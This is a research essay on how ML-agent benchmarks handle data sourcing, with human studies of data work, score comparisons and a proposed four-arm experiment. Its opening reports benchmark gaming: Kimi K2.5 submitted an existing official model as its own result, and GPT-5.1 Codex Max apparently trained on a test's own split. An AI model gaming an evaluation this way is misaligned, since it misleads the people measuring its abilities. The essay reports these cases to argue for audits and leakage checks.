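The first four defences check for a forbidden source or action, while a private test measures whether the improvement is real. A benchmark that lets agents find their own data needs both kinds of check, because even a private test with new questions can't show that an agent submitted someone else's finished model. Kimi K2.5 did this in one PostTrainBench run after its own training attempts failed, and the official model it submitted would also do well on new questions.

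Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail with audit results, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner part of the test. For agents that gather their own data, the trail should also list every training source, including the exact version and section of each dataset. Liu and colleagues already require their agent to record these details. If GPT-5.1 Codex Max had kept such a record, anyone could have seen that it used the "train" section of the function-calling test and compared that section with the evaluation questions.

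## Studies of people doing the work

Machine-learning projects get their data in many ways, so no single way of supplying data in a benchmark matches them all. Testini and colleagues note that a project may skip some of the sixteen activities on their list and do the rest in any order. CRISP-DM, a popular model of the data-mining process from 2000, starts from a fixed goal and existing data. The researchers who compiled the list of sixteen thought this left out much of modern practice, so they added activities such as discovering new data sources and acquiring data through sensors or apps. Studies of people at work give some idea of how much those additions matter.

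### Harm that starts in data collection

*"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 53 people who build AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection and loan decisions. Twenty-three worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The interviewers asked them how they obtained their data, what went wrong and when they noticed.

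The study's main finding concerns "data cascades", in which an early data problem causes a series of worse problems later. About 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Sambasivan and colleagues traced the cascades to four main causes.

| Cause | Share of interviewees affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the physical world | 54.7% | Wind or rain moves a sensor, or dust settles on a lens |
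| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | Engineers decide what a medical label means without a clinician |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Health workers have to collect data on top of their normal jobs |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Missing records make months of data unusable |

Problems of the first kind could take two or three years to appear, usually after the model was in use. An ordinary held-out test can easily miss them. If every picture in a collection comes from the same clean camera, a model can do well on the test pictures and still fail once the lens gets dirty. MLE-bench's same-distribution rule makes its grades fairer but keeps it from testing for this kind of failure.

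Requiring an agent to find its own data would not test for it either. The team with the dirty lens needed someone to visit the camera, and a better web search would not have helped. Most of the interviewees in India and Africa had to collect data from scratch, often through local partners, because little suitable data existed. Those in the United States could more often use existing sources.

Sambasivan and colleagues chose high-stakes fields, where data are often scarce and people have good reason to remember failures, so the 92% isn't an estimate for machine learning in general. The interviews also date from 2020, before ML agents were in use. They are strong evidence that serious faults can start before a model builder receives the dataset, but not of how often this happens in, say, retail forecasting or the post-training of language models.

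### The claim that data work takes 80% of the time

A common argument for testing data skills is that data work takes up 80% of a data scientist's time. The number is older than the surveys people usually cite for it. Many writers attribute it to a 2003 textbook by Tamraparni Dasu and Theodore Johnson, *Exploratory Data Mining and Data Cleaning*. In 2014 the *New York Times* reporter Steve Lohr gave a range of 50% to 80%, based on interviews and expert estimates.

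The best-known survey is the *Data Science Report* (2016) from CrowdFlower, a company that sold data labelling and cleaning. It covered only about 80 data scientists. Later surveys by CrowdFlower and by Anaconda, which distributes software for data science, produced much lower figures.

| Survey | Activities counted as data work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdFlower, 2016 | Cleaning and organising (60%), collecting (19%) | 79% |
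| CrowdFlower, 2017 | Collecting, labelling, cleaning and organising | 51% |
| Anaconda, 2020 | Loading (19%), cleansing (26%) | 45% |
| Anaconda, 2021 | Preparation and cleansing | 39% |

CrowdFlower's 2016 chart showed what data scientists "spend the most time doing", so the 60% may be the share of people for whom cleaning is the largest task, not the share of time spent on it. If ten people each spent 30% of the week cleaning data and less than that on any other task, the share naming cleaning as their largest task would be 100%.

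The falling totals don't show that data work is shrinking, because the surveys covered different people and activities. All four also relied on people's own estimates, and few people record how many hours they spend on each part of a project.

The type of data work matters more than the total when choosing between data conditions. Cleaning and organising make up most of the 79%, and an agent can do both when the benchmark supplies the dataset. Collecting accounts for only 19%, and Anaconda's 2020 list of activities had no entry for finding data. So even if the 80% claim were true, it would mainly be a reason to supply messier datasets, and would be weak evidence on whether agents should have to search the web.

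### How people judge a dataset

Liu and colleagues studied how people find a dataset and decide whether it will do, a part of the job that the time surveys mostly leave out. They surveyed 41 people with at least two years of experience in data work, each of whom described one successful search and one that failed. Ten of them also gave interviews and talked through how they would choose between several imaginary datasets.

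Most participants did not begin with a fixed specification of the data they needed. One was trying to improve a fraud-detection model and could not tell what extra data would help until they compared candidate datasets with the data the model already used. Another needed to know which variables a dataset contained, but the search page didn't list them, and the column names in the file were too cryptic to understand without a separate guide.

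People checked datasets in stages. They used titles, column names and samples to discard most candidates, and did slower checks only on the promising ones. At first, they were reassured just to see that documentation existed. They read it closely later, if something in the data looked wrong.

They also settled for data well below the best available. One participant took a free dataset because its precision was "good enough" and the more precise one cost money. Another passed over a richer but badly structured source for a narrower dataset that would take less time to prepare. PostTrainBench's time limit forces a similar trade-off, but a search benchmark that grades only relevance does not account for the money or time needed to use what the agent finds.

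What people checked depended on how they planned to use the data. Those who fed it into a model or another automated process cared most about the data's structure, distribution and collection method, because faults in these would carry through to the results. A journalist could accept a flawed dataset and explain the flaws to readers. Only 18 of the 72 cases that Liu and colleagues sorted by purpose involved automated processes, so much of their evidence comes from analysis and reporting rather than model building.

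In the second part of the study, Liu and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 36 participants who had thought aloud while using Pneuma-Seeker, a system that finds tables, processes them and drafts an answer to a question. The questions concerned either consumer fraud or the environment. One version of the system offered only chat, while the other also showed its code, intermediate tables and source data.

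The system made it much easier to reach a possible answer, but participants still had to check it. One recalculated a comparison by hand and found that the system had matched records by beach name, although different beaches can share a name. Another noticed that the numbers in an intermediate table were inconsistent and redid the whole task.

In the first part of the study, people asked whether a dataset suited their purpose. With the AI system, however, they mostly asked whether it had used the data correctly, and paid less attention to how complete the data were or how they had been collected. A system can analyze a table correctly even when it is the wrong table for the question. Seeing the system's working could also make people less careful, and one participant accepted its summary without comparing it with the file.

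The AI system may not have caused the whole shift, because the two parts involved different people and different tasks. The second group also had to report both the system's answer and their own, which would draw anyone's attention to the answer. A fairer test would give the same search task to two similar groups, one with the system and one without, and include some datasets that look suitable but have a serious flaw in how they were collected.

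Still, someone supervising an ML agent would probably face the same temptation. The agent's code and the trained model's score are easy to inspect, while finding out how strangers collected a downloaded dataset can take days.

### Success rates at OpenAI

Records of agents at work could show more directly which parts of AI research they can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), gives estimates for different kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the second report's main figures.

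| Tasks given to agents | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

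Agents were about three times as successful at monitoring as at writing serving code, so their average success rate over all research tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. Neither EconoTimes nor OpenAI's September report gives a separate rate for data collection, and it would be wrong to assume that agents find data about as well as they do the average task.

The September report sorts the output of OpenAI's agents into six phases of research and counts data work under "Build", which also covers code. The phases come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty research tasks modelled on a US government database of jobs. Epoch AI's rule was to split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. By that rule, downloading a public dataset and negotiating access to a private one belong in separate entries, because an agent can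 already download public data, while access to private data depends on another organisation's consent.

Even a separate success rate for data work would need careful interpretation, because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. If they gave agents only easy data tasks, the rate would look high. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that changes in these choices may explain some of the rise since March. In September, OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It is usually clear whether a bug fix worked, but the value of a dataset may become clear only after a long training run, so data tasks could be left out more often.

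The success rates also depend on how much human help is allowed. The November figures are for work done without intervention. In the earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. PostTrainBench allows no such help, although in a workplace a single remark about a mislabelled dataset could save hours.

### Data work that a web search can't do

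A lot of data work depends on other people. One participant in Liu and colleagues' study struggled to search an internal database until a colleague pointed to the right dataset. Another asked a data provider whether it had collected something unlikely to exist elsewhere. A journalist said that talking to the person who published a dataset was always more informative than reading the documentation.

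Other data cost money or need someone's permission. A hospital may have the records a project needs but be unable to share them without a legal agreement. Some data don't exist yet, so a team has to install sensors, run a survey or pay specialists to label examples. An agent could help with much of this by drafting the agreement, comparing prices or writing instructions for the labellers. But the work can't finish until other people act, which can take weeks, while a PostTrainBench run lasts ten hours.

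None of the open-sourcing benchmarks covers this work, and none of the 15 evaluations of AI assistants that Testini and colleagues reviewed includes acquiring data. A benchmark could simulate part of this work. Some evaluations already give agents a simulated user to talk to, and a similar program could play a data provider who knows about a flaw that the documentation omits. The agent would do well only if it asked. This would test whether an agent knows what to ask, but not whether a real provider would reply.

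A benchmark that supplies the dataset remains the better match for teams that already hold their data, especially if the data are as untidy and badly documented as those Liu and colleagues' participants described. A benchmark that makes the agent find its own data is a closer match for post-training a language model, but a poor one for Sambasivan and colleagues' field projects, which had to collect their data on site. The fraud-detection project falls between the two because it had its own data and was looking for more, as DataMaster did in its runs on Kaggle competitions.

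But a benchmark doesn't have to copy the way people work. Testini and colleagues point out that nobody automated lamplighting by building robots to climb lampposts, because electric light made the climbing unnecessary. Agents may write examples that a human team would have spent months collecting. This works best when the language model already has the knowledge the examples need to contain. Generated examples can't replace a measurement nobody has made, such as how a particular hospital's scanner distorts an image.

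## Whether gains carry over, and the experiment that would show it

A safety team that wants to know how far agents can automate post-training may have only MLE-bench scores. A hospital choosing an agent to work with its own records may have only PostTrainBench scores. These scores are useful to them only if results carry over between tasks that supply the data and tasks that require the agent to find it.

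Results could carry over in three ways. The same language models might perform best under both conditions. A scaffold or training method built for one condition might also help under the other. Or a dataset that produced a good model might do so again with another recipe or base model. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Whether the same models come out ahead

The obvious test is to compare how the two benchmarks rank the same models, but few models have comparable scores on both. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran several recent models on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, using both their own scaffold and a general coding scaffold, either Claude Code or Codex. *TrainExplorer* gives PostTrainBench averages for two of these models, with SmolLM3-3B as the base model.

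| Language model | Medals, MLExpert's scaffold | Medals, coding scaffold | PostTrainBench, SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 30.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol beats Kimi K3 on PostTrainBench. On MLE-bench Lite, it wins with one scaffold and ties with the other. With only two models, a rank correlation between the benchmarks would be uninformative because it can only be 1 or −1, or undefined if the models tie.

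The MLE-bench ranking is also fragile. Each of the 22 competitions counts for 4.5 points, so only one medal separates the four models in MLExpert's scaffold. GLM-5.3 ties for second place in that scaffold but ranks first with the coding scaffolds.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on both PostTrainBench and MLE-bench. Rank and colleagues ran both models on PostTrainBench in the OpenCode scaffold and measured averages of 21.6% for 3.1 Pro and 14.9% for 3 Pro. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared them on MLE-bench in AIRA2.

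Both pairs fit the idea that rankings carry over, but a stronger language model would probably lead on both benchmarks even if finding data and training models were separate skills. With a larger sample, researchers could use a third test, such as one of general programming, to estimate how much of the agreement is due to general ability.

*DataMaster* (Du et al.) lists five systems with scores on both benchmarks. Four of them run on the same language model, GLM-5, which removes some of the differences in general ability. The PostTrainBench scores are plain averages over the seven tests for Qwen3-1.7B.

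| System | MLE-bench Lite medals | Place | PostTrainBench average | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataMaster | 68.2% | 1 | 31.2% | 1 |
| Dataset-search agent with Claude Code | 59.1% | 2 | 8.5% | 5 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 40.9% | 3 | 15.7% | 3 |
| Claude Code | 36.4% | 4 | 11.5% | 4 |
| Codex, on GPT-5.2-Codex | 22.7% | 5 | 18.5% | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses d, the difference between a system's two places, and n, the number of systems:

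ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Two systems each move three places between the two rankings and the rest stay where they are, so the sum of d² is 18 and ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. Taken at face value, that means the rankings are almost unrelated.

However, two of the rows are doubtful. *DataMaster* states in its appendix that its team did not run ML-Master 2.0 on PostTrainBench, although the main table gives that system a score on every test, and that the Codex result comes from Rank and colleagues' paper. Without these two rows, three systems remain and ρ is 0.5, which means only that two neighbouring systems have swapped places.

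The dataset-search agent finds datasets and passes them to Claude Code to adapt. On Kaggle tasks, which come with data, adding the search agent raised the medal rate by 23 points. On PostTrainBench, which provides no data, the combination scored 8.5%, the same as the untrained base model.

It would be odd if finding data helped only where data was already available. A failure in training seems more likely, because almost any tidy set of questions and answers should raise a base model's score. If training did fail, the reversal is weak evidence about the data the agent found.

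Even a perfect match would prove little with so few systems. Two unrelated rankings of four systems would agree completely one time in 24 and be exact opposites just as often. The usual 5% significance test counts both outcomes, so a perfect match would pass it only with at least five systems. Estimating a moderate correlation convincingly would take dozens. All the systems would have to use the same scaffold, or at least each would have to use the same one on both benchmarks.

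### Whether scaffolds help under both conditions

DataMaster is the best example of a scaffold that helps under both conditions. With GLM-5, it came first on both benchmarks, far ahead of Claude Code with the same language model. But its developers designed it for both, and it can search the web in either. Similar results from a scaffold built for one benchmark and then tried on the other would be stronger evidence that gains carry over.

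A later test also shows how much the advantage depends on the language model. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scaffolds on PostTrainBench, all running on Kimi K3 and training Qwen3-4B. The table lists its results beside the earlier ones, again as plain averages.

| Set-up | GLM-5 training Qwen3-1.7B | Kimi K3 training Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 8.5% | 28.1% |
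| Claude Code | 11.5% | 43.7% |
| DataMaster | 31.2% | 31.4% |

DataMaster gained 22.7 points over the base model with GLM-5 but only 3.3 with Kimi K3, while Claude Code gained 3.0 with GLM-5 and 15.6 with Kimi K3. Yaxin Du and Xiyuan Yang lead both papers, so poor knowledge of DataMaster probably doesn't explain its smaller gain with Kimi K3.

AutoTrainess, the set of written procedures and tools from Yu and colleagues, shows a similar pattern. It raised the weighted average from 12.1% to 19.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about twice its gain with the stronger GPT-5.4. In the Kimi K3 comparison, it scored 30.8%, well below Claude Code.

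One plausible reason is that a scaffold makes some of the model's decisions for it. For example, AutoTrainess requires all training to go through one software package, LlamaFactory, and all supervised fine-tuning to adjust every parameter of the model being trained. Such rules prevent mistakes by a weak model but may stop a strong one from choosing a better method. However, the base model also changed in the DataMaster comparison, so the agent's language model may not be the only cause.

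*RSI-Master* also reports a test in which the language model and base model stayed the same. It gave two coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, the part of its system that limits experiments to approved operations and records the results. Claude Code's average rose from 43.7% to 51.3%, while Codex's barely changed, from 43.3% to 43.5%.

If a scaffold's benefit can disappear within PostTrainBench when its surroundings change, success on MLE-bench is weak evidence that the scaffold will help on PostTrainBench. The complete RSI-Master system reached 54.5%, the best result in the Kimi K3 comparison. It also improved base models in law, medicine and physics, but those tests all involve post-training a language model, so they don't establish whether the system would help with a Kaggle competition.

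### Whether training an agent helps under both conditions

Developers can also improve an agent by training the language model inside it. Du, Shi and colleagues trained MLExpert, a 35-billion-parameter model, for machine-learning work in three stages. They trained it first on examples of general coding and tool use, then on a stronger model's attempts at machine-learning and scientific tasks, and finally on its own attempts. They excluded competitions that overlap with MLE-bench.

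| Stage | Medals on MLE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.9% |
| After general coding examples | 47.0% |
| After machine-learning examples | 62.1% |
| After learning from its own attempts | 72.7% |

The improvement carried over to another scaffold, Claude Code. With it, the starting model won medals in 42.4% of competitions, and the trained model won them in 69.7%.

The trained model also did better on other kinds of tasks. Of ten tasks based on papers in Nature journals, it clearly beat the published result on five, while the starting model did so on none. This is only partly a test of new skills, because the training included tasks built from 164 other papers in those journals. In another test, each model designed a scaffold to help GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, solve competition mathematics. GPT-4.1-nano solved 43.7% of held-out problems with the trained model's scaffold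 and 23.3% with the starting model's.

The second result in particular suggests that MLExpert learned something general about running experiments and improving a solution. But none of these tests requires the agent to find its own training data, so the effect on that ability remains unknown.

A direct test would give the data to some agents and withhold it from others, with the target and everything else the same. None of *DataMaster*, *AutoTrainess*, *RSI-Master* and *MLExpert* reports such a test. The closest is the trial in which DataMaster won nine medals in ten competitions with web search and eight without it. Both versions had the competition's own data, so the trial measures what extra data adds when an agent already has enough to work with.

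### Whether a better dataset stays better

DataMaster also provides the clearest test of a dataset under a second training recipe. When the DataFlex training system trained on DataMaster's best data, the average score was 12 points lower than with DataMaster's own training. The loss varied widely across the individual tests.

| Test | Base model | DataMaster's training | DataFlex, same data | Share of the gain kept |
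|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.0% | 49.4% | 48.4% | 97% |
| GPQA | 18.8% | 31.0% | 28.8% | 82% |
| HumanEval | 8.5% | 43.3% | 25.6% | 49% |
| Health | 0.0% | 34.9% | 6.2% | 18% |
| Creative writing | 0.5% | 21.9% | 2.1% | 7% |
| Function calling | 22.6% | 34.3% | 22.6% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0% (one problem) |

Nearly all of the benefit carried over on school mathematics and science questions, but almost none did on creative writing and function calling. This may be because long or strictly formatted replies depend more on details of training, such as how the program marks the end of an answer. That explanation is a guess, because the two systems differ in many ways and *DataMaster* does not examine the cause. DataFlex also changes how it selects and weights examples during training, so the model may not have learned from quite the same data.

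The table still gives a reason not to describe a dataset as simply good or bad. This dataset's value would seem to depend hardly at all on the recipe if we tested it only on GSM8K, but heavily if we tested it only on creative writing.

In Curation-Bench, Kang and colleagues also had Claude Code choose data for SmolVLM, a second base model that takes pictures and text, and it again beat random selection. It also beat random selection with a second pool of examples. Because the agent made new selections for SmolVLM, the result shows that its method of choosing data carries over to another model. The experiment didn't test whether the data it chose for LLaVA would have helped SmolVLM.

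The same is true of RSI-Master's work on a 35-billion-parameter model. The system started fresh runs and beat the official version on a programming test, 41.2% to 37.4%. In their main experiments, *RSI-Master* and *DataMaster* don't reuse a finished dataset, unchanged, to train a second base model. The best evidence on whether gains carry over between models still comes from *AutoData* and DataComp, where selection rules kept working across model sizes. Those rules pick pretraining data from large pools, which is quite different from an agent tailoring a few thousand examples to one test.

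### Reasons to expect gains to carry over

Much of an agent's work is the same wherever its data comes from. The agent has to write programs, keep track of files, notice when a run has failed and decide what to try next.

Yu and colleagues found that 7.6% of GPT-5.4's evaluation commands failed in AutoTrainess with all the procedures in place. The rate rose to 22.8% without the evaluation procedures and to 19.6% without planning and the experiment log. Most of these failures had mundane causes, such as losing track of which version of the model to test. A scaffold that prevents them should also help in a Kaggle competition.

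MLExpert's training also suggests that gains can carry over. General coding examples accounted for 9.1 of the 34.8 points it gained on MLE-bench Lite, though that stage of training was not specific to machine learning.

Some data skills also apply in both conditions. In AutoTrainess, failed training commands rose from 7.2% to 12.7% when the agent worked without its data procedures, because more badly formatted examples reached the training program. An agent that checks its files before training will avoid this problem with both downloaded data and a company's own records.

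### Reasons to doubt it

The methods that work best on MLE-bench depend on a reliable score. For example, in MLExpert's last training stage, the model receives a reward after each experiment for all the decisions it has made since the previous result. An execution error that the model caused earns −1.0, a valid entry below the medal threshold about −0.4, a bronze or silver medal about 1.0, and a gold medal about 2.0. The model also receives a small bonus or penalty depending on whether the entry is better than the last one.

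When Du, Shi and colleagues tried two more standard methods that reward the result of a whole run, the medal rate fell from 62.1% before this stage to 56.1% and 60.6%. The methods differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that frequent, trustworthy scores matter a great deal.

PostTrainBench gives the agent scores through its test script, but a real project aimed at a new skill may have no test. Gains from MLE-bench may therefore carry over more easily to PostTrainBench than to such a project.

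Practice on Kaggle competitions also gives an agent few chances to learn which unfamiliar datasets are worth downloading.

The other problem is the time that searching takes. On MLE-bench Lite, DataMaster ran 641 steps to search for data, averaging 21.3 minutes each, and 340 steps to prepare data and train on it, averaging 50.6 minutes each. Searching took about 44% of the total step time, but web search added only one medal in the ten-competition trial. A scaffold built to search openly for data can waste a lot of time when the task already comes with good data.

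In the opposite direction, an agent used to supplied data must spend some of its training time searching. *RSI-Master* reports that between the sixth and twelfth hours of a PostTrainBench run, Claude Code gained 1.8 points, Kimi Agent Swarm 2.4, Codex 4.4 and RSI-Master 6.4. If searching took several hours, the resulting loss in score could be as large as the differences between leading agents.

These arguments aren't conclusive, but they suggest that gains in reliability should carry over most easily, and gains from searching over hundreds of scored programs least easily. If so, an agent that often crashes would improve under both conditions when given a better scaffold, while an already reliable agent might improve under only one.

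### A four-arm experiment

Researchers could separate the effect of finding data from the effect of designing a recipe by running one agent on the same targets in four experimental arms. In each arm, the agent either receives a dataset or finds one, and either uses a fixed recipe or designs its own.

| Arm | Data | Recipe | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-and-supplied | Supplied | Fixed | Nothing, so no agent is needed |
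| Free-and-supplied | Supplied | Free | Designs the recipe |
| Fixed-and-found | Found by the agent | Fixed | Finds or generates the data |
| Free-and-found | Found by the agent | Free | Does both |

PostTrainBench's four base models and seven original tests could serve as the targets. Its normal rules already match those of the free-and-found arm. The fixed-and-found arm would work like Curation-Bench, except that the agent could take data from any permitted source instead of from a pool.

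The supplied data should be locked. If the agent could clean it in the free-and-supplied arm, that arm would differ from fixed-and-supplied in both the recipe and the data. All the agent arms should have the same ten hours, because searching for data leaves less time to train and the comparison should include that effect.

Ding and colleagues provide a good model for the fixed recipe. They fix the training budget, the optimisation settings, the evaluation and the rule for choosing which saved version of the model to keep. The four-arm experiment should also keep in-loop and held-out scores separate, as they do, and use new questions for the final grade.

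The quantity of interest is the interaction, which measures whether freedom over the recipe is worth more when the agent also finds the data:

I = (free-and-found) − (free-and-supplied) − (fixed-and-found) + (fixed-and-supplied)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four arms have these average scores:

| | Data supplied | Data found by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe | 20 | 24 |
| Agent's own recipe | 26 | 33 |

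Designing the recipe adds 6 points with the supplied data and 9 with found data, so the interaction is 33 − 26 − 24 + 20 = 3 points. The extra 3 points could come from the agent fitting its recipe to the data it found, for example by making fewer passes over a large but repetitive set.

The interaction could also be negative. If the last arm scored 27, it would be 27 − 26 − 24 + 20 = −3. This could happen because the agent lost training time, or because both kinds of freedom solve the same problem. For example, if the base model fails mainly because it answers in the wrong format, either a suitable dataset or a suitable recipe might fix that, and having both would add little. The researchers would need to read the run records to tell these cases apart.

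The choice of supplied dataset also affects the result, because the agent's own search would look better against a poor dataset than against an excellent one. The dataset could also change the interaction if the fixed recipe suited it unusually well. Repeating the supplied-data arms with a second dataset would show how much the conclusion depends on the first.

### How many runs it would take

The number of runs needed depends on how much an agent's score varies between full runs, each covering all 28 combinations of model and test. A standard deviation of 2 points is a reasonable first assumption for the overall average. A difference of 3 points is worth detecting, because only 3.5 points separated first from fifth place in the first PostTrainBench results.

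The usual approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

n = k × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, Δ is the difference to detect, and k is the number of arms in the comparison whose averages are noisy. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ.

Comparing two arms means k = 2, so each arm needs 2 × 4 × 7.84 / 9, or about 7 runs. The interaction involves four averages, but the fixed-and-supplied arm needs no agent, so researchers can easily repeat its training until they know its average very precisely. That leaves k = 3, or about 11 runs in each of the other three arms. If the fixed-and-supplied average were as uncertain as the others, k would be 4 and each arm would need about 14 runs.

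Rank and colleagues estimate that renting a GPU costs up to about $30 for a ten-hour task, or $840 for a full run. Three arms of 11 runs each would therefore cost up to 33 × $840 = $27,720, plus a little for the arm without an agent. The actual cost could be much lower, since many agents stop early. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged about four hours per task, which would reduce the cost of a full run to about $340.

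Using the language model costs extra. Rank and colleagues give this cost "per run" without defining a run, and report about $420 for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The figures are almost certainly for the full set of 28 tasks. That agent's HumanEval task with Gemma-3-4B cost only $4.62, although it lasted more than nine hours. If $420 were the price of one task, this would be about a ninetieth of the usual amount. Spread over 28 tasks, $420 comes to $15 each, which is much more plausible.

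On that reading, the 33 runs would add about $20,000 to $25,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 ($600 to $750 each) and less than $1,200 for GPT-5.2 (under $35 each). These prices are from early 2026, and newer models may cost more or less.

### How noisy the scores are

The assumed standard deviation of 2 points may be too low. Rank and colleagues report the spread over three runs for each of ten agents. It ranges from 0.8 to 4.5 points, with a median of 2.4 and a pooled value of about 2.5. At 2.5 points, testing the interaction would require 17 runs in each of the three agent arms.

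A standard deviation estimated from three runs is also very rough. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from about half the estimate to six times the estimate.

Some of the published figures also conflict. Rank and colleagues report the same average for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, 19.7%, in their main results and in a comparison of reasoning settings, but the standard deviation is 2.5 points in the first and 8.3 in the second. The second figure may be a misprint, but if it is right, detecting the interaction would take about 180 runs in each arm.

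The function-calling figure for this agent is also puzzling. With a weight of 0.0746, that test's standard deviation of 50.8 points would alone give the overall average a spread of 3.8 points. The overall figure of 2.5 is possible only if variation on the other tests happened to offset this, or if the two figures measure different things.

| Comparison | Standard deviation | Runs per agent arm | Total agent runs | GPU cost, up to |
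|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, 3-point difference | 2 | 7 | 14 | $11,760 |
| 3-point interaction, three agent arms | 2 | 11 | 33 | $27,720 |
| 3-point interaction, three agent arms | 2.5 | 17 | 51 | $42,840 |
| 3-point interaction, four agent arms | 2 | 14 | 56 | $47,040 |

A sensible plan would start with a few full runs in each arm and use the spread in their scores to decide how many more are needed. Scores will probably vary less in the arm with a fixed recipe, because the agent can't ruin a run there by choosing a training program that crashes.

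More runs would make the result more certain only for these seven tests. If one test behaves unusually, as function calling often does, repeating it won't show what would happen with other skills. Some of the budget might be better spent on tests of other skills, including a few with no well-known training set.

### Extending the experiment to rankings, scaffolds and datasets

With a single agent, the experiment shows whether data and recipe choices affect each other, but not whether two agents would switch ranks when they have to find their own data. To test that, researchers would run both agents in the free-and-supplied and free-and-found arms and compare the gap between them in each arm. If agent A led agent B by 4 points with supplied data and by 1 point with found data, the lead would have shrunk by 3 points. Noise in all four averages would affect that figure, so the comparison needs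 14 runs per arm, which would cost up to $47,040 in GPU time.

The same design would test whether a scaffold's gains carry over. The two agents would run on the same language model, one with the new scaffold and one without it. A benefit of 5 points in both arms would be good evidence that the scaffold helps under either data condition. Repeating the test with a second language model would be worthwhile, because DataMaster's advantage shrank with Kimi K3 and a larger base model.

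Testing the datasets would cost much less, because the agents have already done the search. Researchers could save every dataset the agents found and train other base models on it, using two or three different recipes. If training takes two GPU-hours per task, one full set of 28 tasks costs about $170 at $3 per GPU-hour. Researchers could already do this with datasets from past PostTrainBench runs, wherever the files or an exact record of the sources survive.
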